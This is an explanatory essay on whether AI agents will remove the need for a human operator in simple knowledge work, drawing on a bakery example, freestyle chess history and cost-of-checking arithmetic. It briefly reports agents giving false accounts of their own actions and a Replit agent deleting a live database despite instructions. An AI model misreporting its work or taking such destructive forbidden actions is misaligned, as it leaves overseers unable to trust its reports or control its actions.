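# Will AI tools that people direct make the person unnecessary in simple knowledge work?

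## What the operator does, and what it would mean to do without one

Much routine computer work now starts with a person typing a request to an AI tool. These tools run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to write prose and code. The newer tools can also open files, browse the web and run the code they have written. A shop owner who wants a web page or a week of social media posts no longer needs anyone to write the code or captions. Someone still has to say what the page or posts are for, look at the results and put them online.

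The *operator* is the person who instructs the AI tool, corrects it and accepts the result. The *client* is the person or firm that wants the result, and may be the operator or hire one. Some people expect simple work to stop needing an operator within a few years as the tools improve, while others think a person will still have to make decisions, check the work and take responsibility for it.

### Two tasks, step by step

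Suppose the owner of a small bakery wants a one-page website and hires a freelancer, who will build it with an AI tool. The owner decides that the page should have the opening hours, the address, some photographs and a form for ordering birthday cakes. Such a list is rarely complete. The owner has probably not thought about whether the page should show prices, or which inbox the orders should go to, so the freelancer first has to ask. The freelancer then writes the instruction, supplies the photographs and gives the tool access to the account that hosts the site.

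A test in Mollick (2026), *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gives an idea of how much the operator still has to correct. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, to rebuild a notoriously hard 1941 literature course as an engaging website. The first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course with tests. The second was a children's game with bells to ring. More feedback produced a site that Mollick estimated would have taken people months to build. The model made each fix in minutes, but only after Mollick had pointed out the problem.

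Checking is a separate job, though the same person often does both in one sitting. It means finding out whether the output is good enough to use, including in the places where it looks fine. On the bakery's page, the freelancer sends a test order through the form, opens the page on a phone and compares the Sunday hours with the sign on the door. The tool's own report is a poor substitute for these checks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) found 4,367 posts describing an agent that departed from what its user expected, out of 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. In one case, the tool reported that it had updated fifteen files, but the user found one unchanged. False accounts of the tool's own actions made up about 10% of the 6,623 failures in those posts. People post about what annoys them, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason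 to test the form.

Then somebody publishes the page under the bakery's name. If the form loses an order for a wedding cake, the customer rings the bakery, and the bakery rings the freelancer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes the same division in medicine, finance and law, where workers can hand over a task while remaining responsible for it.

The week of posts involves the same steps as the website, but the effort is distributed differently. The owner picks the subjects, such as a new rye loaf and the holiday closing on Friday. The operator asks the tool for five captions with pictures, rejects one that sounds too corporate, and checks that the holiday is on Friday. Each post is less work than the website, but the job comes back every Monday and the facts change. Parts of a website can be tested, such as whether the form sends an email, but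 whether a caption sounds like this particular bakery is a matter of taste, and the owner is the judge. Deleting a bad post takes seconds, but some customers will already have read it.

### From chatbots to agents

In 2022 the operator would have had far more to do. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, sort coding tools into two generations by where the execution happens. First-generation tools propose text. GitHub Copilot (previewed in June 2021) and ChatGPT (released in November 2022) could write code for the bakery's page, but a person had to paste it into a file, run it, read the error message and ask another question. Second-generation tools operate the computer. They open and edit files, run commands, read the errors and try again.

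This second kind of tool is an *agent*, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out many steps by itself after one instruction. According to Quispe and Xu, no widely used tool worked this way before March 2024, and agents reached a mass market between November 2024 and May 2025. Over roughly the same period, the best models went from fixing 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports, to fixing more than 70% of those in a human-vetted version.

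The jobs have grown longer too. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the software tasks the company's models could complete grew from ones that take a person about four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the frontier is now tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

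Those lengths come mostly from tasks with a checkable answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Work inside companies is even messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. The estimated task lengths were 33 times those supported by OpenAI's data and 41 times those supported by Google's. Task lengths also don't measure the *automation rate*, the share of whole projects that an agent completes to a standard a paying client would accept.

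Task length is hardly an obstacle for the bakery, though, because an agent can produce a one-page site from one instruction. The agent still lacks the owner's taste and the date of the holiday. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and that its advantage shows on long or difficult tasks. This suggests that raw ability is no longer the main limit on small jobs.

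### Which work counts as low-effort

Both of the bakery's jobs are *low-effort knowledge work*, which means computer work that is short, familiar, easy to redo, and of little consequence if it is wrong. Because the work is familiar, models have learned from thousands of similar pages and posts, and the operator knows what a decent one looks like.

All four marks have to hold, and a small addition can remove one. If the page starts taking card payments, it is still short and familiar, but a mistake can now cost money. A post that describes a cake as free of nuts is still a single sentence, but an error in it could put a customer in hospital. Noticing that one of the week's five posts carries this kind of risk may be the most useful thing the operator does that week.

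### Two ways to lose the operator

The bakery could stop paying the freelancer for two different reasons. The owner might take over the tool, typing the request, rejecting the first version and testing the form. The bakery then no longer needs a hired operator, but the owner still has to do the operator's work, which takes up the evening. Alternatively, nobody might operate the tool. An agent would draft next week's posts from the calendar and the list of new products and publish them, and the owner would first read them after they were published.

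Only the second case is *automation*, in which the AI does a task from start to finish without a person directing it. It is also the only case of full *operator displacement*, meaning the task no longer needs anyone to direct the tool. When an owner directs the tool, that is still *augmentation*, in which the AI helps a person who stays involved.

| Step | Freelancer drives | Owner drives | Nobody drives |
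|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is wanted | Owner | Owner | Owner, once, in a standing instruction |
| Instructing and correcting | Freelancer | Owner | Nobody |
| Checking | Freelancer, then owner | Owner | Nobody, or another program |
| Publishing | Freelancer | Owner | The agent |
| Answering for the result | Owner, and freelancer under contract | Owner | Owner |

Programmers provide some evidence of what happens when people direct an AI tool in work that is new to them. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the month when developers first used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Some may have started using the agent because they had just decided to start a project in a new language, so the agent may not have caused the whole rise.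 The developers also already knew how to program. In Quispe and Xu's model, delegated work is worth nothing to a person who cannot specify and verify it, and a bakery owner may or may not be able to specify and verify a website.

Mollick tried something close to working without an operator. He told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than twenty minutes of attention a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about park and water projects before they go out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues and began setting up scheduled tasks. Mollick stopped it before launch because he worried that it would charge customers for a poor product. He guessed that a few hours of human work a week would make the service good enough.

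Neither route is the same as *job displacement*, which means that firms employ or hire fewer people because of AI. *The Capability Ladder* (Memari and Rudolph, 2026) defines displacement as the net fall in demand for labour, after accounting for both the tasks that machines take over and the effects of higher productivity. The freelancer who loses the bakery's work may fill those hours working for a florist whose site is harder to build. Jobs can also disappear while a person still directs every task. If a designer at an agency can direct three sites in the time that one used to take, the agency may hire fewer designers.

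How much an agent does alone depends partly on the people who design it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user, each with less to do than the last: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper uses "operator" only for a user who does all the long-term planning, but in the wider sense everyone except the observer is an operator. It argues that developers can choose any of these levels for the same model. OpenAI made such a choice with an early web-browsing agent, which handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details (Axios, *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, 2025).

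Memari and Rudolph hold that each step up in autonomy calls for more human supervision, whereas Feng and colleagues describe a user who has less to do as autonomy rises. Both can be right if the first describes how much supervision is wise and the second how much is needed to operate the product. A bakery can skip the extra supervision, and whether that would be foolish depends on how much harm a bad post could do.

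### When a person is worth keeping

Keeping a person on a task pays when

(fall in the chance of failure) × (cost of a failure) > (cost of the person's time).

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a failed web page costs the bakery $200 in lost orders and repairs, and checking a page costs $15 of somebody's time. If the tool fails on 20% of pages and checking reduces that to 5%, each check saves an average of $30, twice its cost, so the bakery keeps the person. If a better model fails on only 6% of pages and checking reduces that to 3%, each check saves an average of $6, which is less than its cost, so the bakery no longer keeps the person.

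The person in the second case still halves the number of failures. But unchecked failures cost the bakery only $12 a page on average, so even a perfect checker would not be worth the $15. A client can therefore have good reason to drop the operator during the centaur phase, the period in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

The same three-point reduction is worth far more for a payment system. If a failure there costs $50,000, cutting the failure rate from 6% to 3% saves $1,500, enough to pay for 25 hours of checking at $60 an hour.

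Huang and colleagues work with a fuller version of the condition, which also counts the repair. In simplified notation, the net gain from checking is

(1 − p) × d × (B × w − R) − V,

where p is the chance that the AI's output was right, d the chance that the check catches an error, B the difference in value between success and failure, w the chance that redoing the work succeeds, R the cost of redoing it and V the cost of the check. If repairing an error on the bakery's page takes $40 of the freelancer's time and always works, the first check saves $24 instead of $30, which still covers its cost. Huang and colleagues also prove that small differences in a worker's ability to check can produce abrupt switches between checked and unchecked delegation. The bakery's arithmetic has a similar edge. If checks always caught three failures in four and repairs cost nothing, the check would pay for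 itself at a failure rate of 11% and lose money at 9%.

In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker and the institution can lose different amounts from the same failure, so a worker can rationally skip a check that the institution would want. If a failed page costs the freelancer only $50 in goodwill, the first check is worth $7.50 to the freelancer and $30 to the bakery. This conflict doesn't arise when the owner directs the tool.

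The condition also treats all failures as equally serious and equally easy to catch, though they may differ in both. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of agents to rate different kinds of failure, and the kinds they rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. If the users are right, checking removes the less severe failures first, so it prevents less harm than the fall in the failure rate suggests.

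In November 2026, none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees when the research group tested them on its own staff's work, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The group had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the test because the earlier Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*. A bad chart is usually easy to spot and takes little effort to replace.

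## The view that the operator's role will be short-lived

Some people expect tools to get so good at most simple computer work that directing them is no longer worth anyone's time, and Epoch's chart task is a small example of this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a version of this view in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat on 12 February 2026. He said that software was already in its centaur phase and that demand for software engineers might even rise during it, but that the phase might be very brief.

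The prediction about demand is consistent with the rest of Amodei's view. While a person and an AI tool do better together than either alone, each engineer can build more, so software gets cheaper and customers may order more of it. A good year for hiring engineers would therefore not be evidence against his view.

Amodei has an obvious interest in making this prediction, because Anthropic sells such tools and a tool that will soon need no operator is worth more to a buyer. But Amodei also sees the company's models before outsiders do. Douthat's introduction, quoted in New Savanna's *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026), calls Amodei "something of a utopian" about AI's benefits who also sees grave dangers, so the prediction is hardly just a sales pitch.

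### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to a simple task such as the bakery's web page, the argument runs:

1. AI tools already do most of the execution.
2. Their failure rate on simple tasks keeps falling.
3. A person costs money and delays the work.
4. So past some point the person's help is worth less than it costs, and keeping the person subtracts value.
5. Simple tasks will reach that point soon.

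Tools already do most of the execution, at least in programming. In January 2026, AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's staff build the tool they use, so other firms may be well behind. The figure also doesn't measure how much direction the AI needed. The bakery's freelancer, for example, may write no code and still spend an hour on the page.

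The claim that the failure rate is falling is partly an observation about the past and partly a forecast. Most of the evidence shows that tools now finish much longer tasks than they did in 2024, which isn't quite the same as making fewer mistakes on short ones. Some mistakes on short tasks have little to do with ability. For example, an agent that could build a whole online shop will still publish the wrong Sunday hours if nobody has given it the right ones.

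Involving a person also adds observable expense and delay. An agent can finish a page in minutes and then wait until morning for a freelancer to look at it.

The step from there to the person subtracting value relies on the earlier calculation of when a person is worth keeping. The claim that failures will become rare enough is a forecast. So is the claim that this will happen soon, which nothing in the first four lines supports. To estimate the timing, people look to chess, where the term "centaur" comes from.

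### What happened in chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a chess program. They tied 3–3.

The better-known test came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mix of people and computers. Kasparov recalled, in an essay excerpted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), that the prize money attracted several groups of grandmasters with several computers each. Two American amateurs with three computers won. Kasparov credited their skill at getting their computers to look deeply into a position, in a passage quoted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*. But Jakob Nielsen, who writes about software usability, says in *When Humans Add Negative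 Value* (2025) that the amateurs simply played whatever move the program recommended. Kasparov's version is more plausible, because three computers will sometimes recommend different moves and somebody then has to choose.

That was the first of eight such tournaments up to 2008. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that human-computer teams consistently came top, although chess programs were by then stronger than any human player. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, compared 850 freestyle performances with about as many by computers alone, and the results were more mixed. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the same moves as Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013, but they did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by the average size of their errors. Many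 of the computers' games allowed more thinking time, which may partly explain the worse result.

By November 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen thought the advantage of adding a person to a chess program was about to vanish. His Marginal Revolution post *What are humans still good for?* (2013) listed what people still contributed, such as noticing where two programs disagreed and having both analyze those positions further. Because this takes time, people had added nothing for a while in games of thirty or sixty seconds, but they still helped in correspondence chess, with perhaps a day for each move. Games of ninety minutes were near the point where people stopped helping.

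People remained useful there a little longer. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a tournament in which thirty entrants had ninety minutes a game and could use any tools they liked. Anson Williams and a team of helpers won it that April (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). In 2017 a chess engine won another freestyle tournament, and the best human-computer team came third. The centaur phase in games of this length therefore lasted from about 2005 until some point between 2014 and 2017, though the end date is based on very few tournaments.

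Correspondence chess took longer to change. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes a game that shows what a person could once add. The engines of the time rated a line that won a pawn highest, but it led to a certain draw. Edwards found a rook move whose benefit was beyond what the engines could calculate, and won. Such wins became rare after engines based on neural networks arrived. Edwards took the 32nd world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

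The next final lasted from November 2022 to August 2025. Of its 136 games, 126 were draws, and the other ten were won only because one of the players had died (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten people shared the title. Any improvement the players made on their engines no longer won them games, and nobody can tell from the result whether they made any, because no engine was entered alone.

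### How far a web page resembles a chess game

For years, people drew the opposite lesson from chess. Cowen and Kasparov both presented human-computer teams as a model for work in general, and in 2016 US deputy defense secretary Robert Work spoke of "centaur warfighting". Anyone who found the comparison convincing then can't consistently reject it just because the teams stopped winning. But the comparison has weaknesses whichever side uses it.

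The rules of chess define the goal and settle the result of every game, which is why the engine Leela could learn entirely by playing against itself. No such rules determine whether the bakery's finished page is a success, and the owner hasn't even decided whether to show prices. Part of the operator's work is finding out what the client wants, which has no counterpart in chess. The comparison works better for parts of the job that have a clear test, such as whether the order form sends an email.

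Chess also has an opponent, unlike simple knowledge work. *How To Become A Centaur* objects to picturing people and AI as opponents in a zero-sum game, where one gains only if the other loses. Having an opponent also affects how long an operator is worth keeping. In freestyle chess the other side has a computer too, so a person who improves the play even slightly is worth having. The bakery only needs a page that is good enough, so it could stop needing an operator before the centaur phase ends.

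Chess doesn't support the claim that the phase will be very brief. In ninety-minute games, it lasted at least nine years. Agents reached a mass market in late 2024 and early 2025, so a phase of the same length in software would run into the mid-2030s. In the board game Go, the phase seems to have lasted a year at most, if there was one at all, so there is no typical length across games. Amodei's timing has to rest on how fast AI is improving now, and the recent doubling of task lengths every few months supports his timing better than anything that happened in chess.

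Shoresh and Loewenstein looked more closely at how a weaker partner stops being useful. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur chess players, with versions of Leela, and had the pair play against a third program. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" program chose between their moves. When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40% of the available points and the pair scored 54% under a trained manager. The benefit shrank as Leela got stronger, and with the strongest versions, neither this manager nor an expert chess engine could improve the results by using the weaker partner's moves.

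An "oracle" that could simulate how each choice would play out still found considerable gains from the weaker partner, even in the most lopsided pairs, mostly from a small number of important moves. No people took part, so this only suggests that an operator could still have useful corrections to make long after losing the ability to tell which ones they are.

### Two ways to subtract value

Nielsen's phrase "negative value" covers two different situations. In one, the person improves the result, but their time costs more than the improvement is worth. Nielsen imagines an AI that is right 95% of the time, and a person who raises this to 96% by spending thirty minutes on each task. At $60 an hour, that half-hour costs $30. Since the person prevents one failure per hundred tasks, their work is worth paying for only if a failure costs more than $3,000, and few of the bakery's failures would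 cost that much.

In the other case, the person makes the result worse. Nielsen cites experiments in which people overruled a program that was more accurate than they were. For this to happen, the tool has to be better than the person at the decision in question, not just cheap and fairly good, and the person has to interfere anyway. A freelancer who rewrites a good caption might make it worse, but an owner who corrects the date of the bakery's own holiday almost certainly wouldn't.

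Nielsen also distinguishes agency, such as deciding which video to make, from judgment, such as deciding how to make it. Nielsen expects human judgment to lose its value first, and expects that by 2030 a second AI will do much of the work of filtering creative ideas that people do today. But in November 2025, Nielsen still thought videos made jointly with AI were better than those Google's NotebookLM produced from a single request.

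Daniel Miessler, a security consultant, puts more weight on how badly people do routine work. In *Exactly Why and How AI Will Replace Knowledge Work* (2026), he argues that AI's competition is an average employee in a chaotic company, working from missing or contradictory instructions. Most of the work, he says, consists of emails, reports and code that call for little creativity. In his view, AI is already able to do it and mainly lacks the knowledge that experienced staff have never written down. He also argues that once a process runs well by itself, adding people makes it worse, as it would on a production line that solders phone components. The one role he expects people to keep is deciding what to make, because AI has no desires of its own.

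The production line is a convenient example because somebody has already decided what a finished phone looks like. Miessler argues that written expertise is never lost once somebody has captured it, but complains in the same essay that companies' written procedures keep changing and going out of date. The bakery's opening hours and product list would change too, so somebody would have to keep the agent's instructions current, and that person would still be doing a little of the operator's job. Miessler also has a commercial interest, since the essay promotes Lattice, a system for mapping a company's work that Miessler uses with customers.

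Nielsen and Miessler both expect the client to remain but the work between the client's decision and the finished result to disappear. That work is most of what the bakery pays its freelancer for.

### Why simple tasks should go first

If a person's time costs $15 and a failure costs $200, as at the bakery, even a flawless operator isn't worth paying for once the tool fails on fewer than 7.5% of pages. If a failure costs $50,000, as in the payment system, the same $15 is worth spending until the failure rate falls to 0.03%. A tool could reach the bakery's threshold years before it reached the payment system's. However, the client needs to know the failure rate, which is hard to estimate without checking some of the work.

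The other features of low-effort work also suggest that the operator's role will be short-lived. Agents should fail less often on familiar tasks. If a task is easy to redo, the client can discard a bad result and ask again, without needing a skilled person to correct it. Short tasks also leave a person little time to add anything. If an agent writes a caption in ten seconds, reading it carefully takes longer than writing it. Similarly, in chess, people stopped being able to help computers in one-minute games long before they stopped being able to help in slow ones.

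Nielsen adds that tasks with a single right answer should stop needing an operator before matters of taste do. At the bakery, a failed caption does less harm than a failed order form, which suggests that the operator should leave the captions first. But a program can test the form, while only the owner can say whether a caption sounds like the bakery. The operator may therefore leave different parts of the two jobs at different times.

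### How earlier forecasts turned out

Cowen's 2013 forecast was right about the direction but somewhat early. He suggested that people might already have stopped adding value in ninety-minute games by 2013 or 2014, but Williams's team won its tournament a few months later. Kasparov made the opposite error in May 2017, when he was still confident that a team with the right operator could beat the strongest computers. That month, an engine finished ahead of every such team in the freestyle tournament.

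Edwards warned in 2023 that AI was making correspondence chess irrelevant, and the final that ended in 2025 supported this warning. Tani could not find seventeen qualified players willing to enter the next final, which started with fifteen. Edwards also expected the professions of accountants, doctors, lawyers and others to come under stress by 2033.

There is less evidence outside chess. Cowen imagined someone who trains to help a computer read medical scans, adds value for thirteen years, and then suddenly adds none. For someone who began in 2013, that would happen in 2026. Nielsen's account of the research in late 2025 describes no such sudden drop, but reports that AI assistance made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate. Microsoft's AI chief reportedly made a much bolder forecast, that AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months, a period that runs into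 2027. The forecast comes from a Fortune headline beside Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026).

A forecast can also be right that a machine will be able to run without an operator but wrong about how soon the operator will go. Nielsen gives the example of lifts, which kept their operators long after they could run automatically because passengers felt safer with somebody at the controls.

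## The view that deciding and answering for the work will stay with people

Automation has eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, that of lift operator, according to Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. The two Princeton computer scientists don't expect it to eliminate software engineering. Much of their essay is about jobs, and they argue that companies have blamed AI for layoffs that had other causes. But their case depends on the claim that AI takes over the middle of a task and leaves people the beginning and the end.

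### The decide-execute-deliver sandwich

If a bakery chain wants an online system for ordering cakes, somebody first has to decide how late a customer can cancel, which kitchen bakes the cake when the nearest one is full, and who may see customers' addresses. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the decide layer. The execute layer is designing the system and writing the code. The deliver layer covers testing the system, connecting it to the tills, releasing it to the shops and maintaining it, and somebody also has to answer for it when a cake goes to the wrong town. Teams move back and forth between the layers. For example, a tester who finds two customers booked into the same delivery slot may send the team back to decide how many cakes a van can carry.

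Narayanan and Kapoor argue that writing code was never what held projects up. In the studies they cite, developers spent from 9% to 61% of their time on it, and the argument is weaker the higher that share is. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) cites a study of about 6,000 Microsoft developers, who spent 15% of their time writing or reading code. If a tool did that part instantly, the same team could finish at most 18% more work. At 61%, the team could finish more than two and a half times as much as before.

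Better evidence comes from research on 100,000 developers on GitHub. Coding agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases, the versions that users receive. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the human layers are now the bottleneck. Part of the gap may exist because agents use more lines than a person would for the same feature, and because one release can contain many features. We also can't tell from these figures whether AI will speed up those layers next.

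They think it won't shorten the decide layer because deciding requires people to weigh users' needs, market demand, the organization's priorities and sometimes what regulators allow. Teams that rush this have problems later. Fred Brooks made a related argument forty years ago in the essay *No Silver Bullet*. He argued that some of the difficulty of software comes from clumsy tools, and better tools can remove it. The rest comes from working out exactly what the software should do, which stays hard however fast anyone can write the code.

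Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people can delegate more of these decisions as AI improves. But they argue that once any competitor can hand a decision to a machine, making that decision well no longer gives a firm an advantage, so people move up to harder decisions. They see no end to this because software keeps getting more complex. Their argument fits firms that compete through their software, as the chain might. It fits a single bakery less well, because the bakery competes on its bread and its owner may be content with a web page much like everyone else's.

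They give two reasons why people will keep the deliver layer. The first is that today's AI is too unreliable for a team to release critical software without testing or understanding it. They say elsewhere that capability isn't what protects the outer layers, but this reason rests on a limit in capability that better models could remove. The second is that societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy, even if the technical barriers disappear. They argued this at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. On this view, a software engineer becomes something like a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting. The second reason would hold however much the models improve, but it depends on people making that choice.

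It is also unclear who should be accountable. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), a report on a retreat for senior technologists that June, found that participants kept raising the need for ownership but did not agree on who should have it.

Deciding and answering for the work both require somebody who understands the system, and gaining that understanding takes time. In SWE-chat, a collection of sessions between open-source programmers and coding agents, users more often wanted to understand existing code (19%) than to generate new code (13%). The programmers volunteered their sessions, so they may not be typical.

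In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine learning conference that the outer layers, deciding and delivering, were arguably growing, because projects are easy to start but hard to keep up with when building takes little effort (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI and the 'skinny hamburger, fat bun' problem*). The experience of a team at Yahoo Finance partly supports this. Its work cycles have shrunk from two weeks to a day, and its product chief, George Leimer, says that reviewing and releasing the work is now the major bottleneck. But when feedback arrived at 4:45 p.m. one Friday, the team had a reviewed fix live by 8:30 p.m., so all three layers took less than four hours. On a small change, deciding and delivering can be most of the work and still take little time.

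### Work with the judgement already taken out

In *Can machines replace human workers?*, Fernández-Macías (2026), a researcher at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, draws a similar conclusion from the history of factories. The paper divides labour into two parts. The operational part is making changes that somebody can specify in advance, such as copying each cake order into a spreadsheet. The agentic part is interpreting situations, using judgement, adapting and innovating. For example, when a customer who always buys three cupcakes orders 300, an employee rings to ask whether it is a typing error.

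The paper argues that machines can replace only the operational part of work. Whether a machine can do a job therefore depends more on how an employer has organized it than on what the task is. To automate a job, an employer first has to remove the judgement from it.

The paper's example is Taylorism, a system of factory management named after the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. Managers studied how skilled workers did a job, broke it into small movements and prescribed how to perform each one. Decisions moved to the planning office, leaving workers to repeat the prescribed movements. According to the paper, mechanization typically came after this, when little judgement was left for a machine to replace. A modern office does something similar if it turns customer service into a script and later gives the script to a chatbot.

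Language models don't seem to need that first stage, since nobody reduced caption writing to rules before models learned it from examples. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) describes a general method for the remaining tasks, in which a company pays people to let it record them at work and then trains the next model on the recordings. Fernández-Macías could reply that recording people is just another way of extracting their judgement. But employers could then extract it from almost any computer work, and the theory would no longer imply that the complex kind stays with people.

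In *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, Fernández-Macías (2026) defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals and argues that AI only simulates it, because a system with real agency could refuse and resist as workers can. Models do sometimes refuse instructions, but Fernández-Macías attributes this to statistical variation, since the same model may refuse in one run and comply in another. The paper concludes that responsibility stays with the people who set the goals.

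That conclusion about responsibility is sensible, but it doesn't settle who can do the work. A tool might be able to interpret a situation without being able to originate a goal. The bakery needs someone or something to query the 300 cupcakes, and it doesn't matter to the bakery whether the judgement behind the query is real or simulated.

### Why complex work is harder

Both arguments are more convincing for the chain's ordering system than for a single bakery's web page. A request for "an online system for cake orders" doesn't specify what should happen when an oven breaks. As exe.dev's *claude is not a compiler* points out, high-level goals leave most details open, and each step from a vision to working code involves many more decisions. An agent can ask about the gaps it notices but has to guess at the rest.

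Sometimes only a colleague knows the answer. UC Today's *It’s Time for a Digital Labor Reality Check* describes a large European financial institution that tried to automate loan approvals from a written procedure that looked clear. Data was missing, systems refused valid requests and customers waited indefinitely, because staff had relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. This is one person's recollection of an unnamed institution, but it fits Miessler's complaint that companies leave their most useful knowledge unwritten.

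In other cases there is no answer yet, because people want incompatible things. The chain's shop managers want to take orders until closing time, the kitchens want them by noon, and the finance department wants full payment in advance. An agent can set out the options and recommend one, but the kitchens have little reason to accept its recommendation until somebody with authority over all three groups backs it.

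Errors in complex work can also do serious damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin of SaaStr spent nine days building software with an agent on the coding platform Replit, and reported that it had deleted a live database despite repeated instructions. Siddiqi (2026) notes in *The system around the code* that the fix was to keep the development system separate from the live one, a basic engineering practice. This separation protects the data even when nobody is watching the agent, but somebody has to know that it is needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think such accidents make the news because they are unusual. They also say that better data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work is badly needed, so nobody can be sure how unusual the accidents are.

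### Errors that compound

Long jobs have more places to go wrong. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and every one has to succeed, then

chance that the whole job succeeds = pⁿ.

If each step of a job succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that every step succeeds falls from 90% for five steps to 36% for fifty. For a fifty-step job to reach 90%, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

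The usual objection is that agents find and repair many of their own errors. *Own the Outer Loop* describes agents that carry out a plan, test the results and report back, and *Fragments* (2026) includes debugging in the work that AI is increasingly automating. A mistake at step 12 then needn't ruin the job, because the agent may catch it at step 15. The steps are no longer independent, and the simple formula is too pessimistic. A rough correction is to count a step as failed only if the agent never repairs it:

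| Share of errors the agent repairs | Reliability per step after repairs | All 5 steps succeed | All 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 90% | 36% |
| Three in four | 99.5% | 98% | 78% |
| Nine in ten | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

Agents' recent record on long tasks supports the objection. If a working week of programming contains 240 ten-minute steps, an agent that got each step right 98% of the time and could not repair its errors would finish the week's work less than 1% of the time. By METR's measurements, the longest tasks that agents can complete are now about that length, so agents must be making far fewer errors per step, repairing most of them, or both.

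Errors can also cluster. An agent might misunderstand a few projects completely and do the rest almost perfectly. Its average reliability per step could still be 98%, but far more than 36% of its fifty-step projects would succeed.

But an agent can repair an error only if something reveals it, such as a crash or a failed test. If the agent set the deadline for orders at noon when the chain wanted four o'clock, the software will still run without crashing, and any tests the agent wrote from the same misunderstanding will pass. Self-repair therefore works best in the execute layer and is weakest on the mistakes that Narayanan and Kapoor want people to prevent.

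Ordinary software can fix some agent failures without a better model or a person stepping in. *GenAI-based development platform* (2026) reports that an agent given a long plan would sometimes stop partway through. The solution was a conventional program that controls the workflow around the agent.

### How far this protects a simple task

Building the bakery's one-page site takes few steps, so errors have much less chance to compound. The work also involves few colleagues to consult, and a mistake would do little harm. If the owner has already specified the whole page, nothing is left in the decide layer, and the job is purely operational in Fernández-Macías's terms. Both arguments then seem to imply that the machine can do the job.

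Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish "vibe coding", in which a person tells an agent what to build and barely looks at the result, from "agentic engineering", in which an engineer supervises the agent and answers for its output. They claim that companies shipping production software can't replace engineers with unqualified vibe coders. That leaves plenty of room for vibe coding a throwaway page. They also note that programmers, who mostly carry out others' decisions, are a shrinking group and are paid less than software engineers. Unger and Narayanan (2026) say outright in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that automation is sometimes good.

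Defenders can answer that simple tasks are rarely as fully specified as they look. The bakery's owner hadn't thought about prices or which inbox the orders should go to. *You can ask AI to write the code, but the hard part* gives the example of a charity's chief executive who asks an AI tool which groups of clients stayed longest in each programme. The executive can ask in one sentence and get an answer in a few minutes, but still has to question surprising results, find out where the clients' data goes and take responsibility for decisions based on a query they may not fully understand.

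Leimer blames careless AI output, or "slop," on people who haven't thought enough about what they are putting out. That supports the defenders' claim that deciding what to produce and answering for it matter for quality. It also shows that many people skip those steps when a bad result has few consequences for them.

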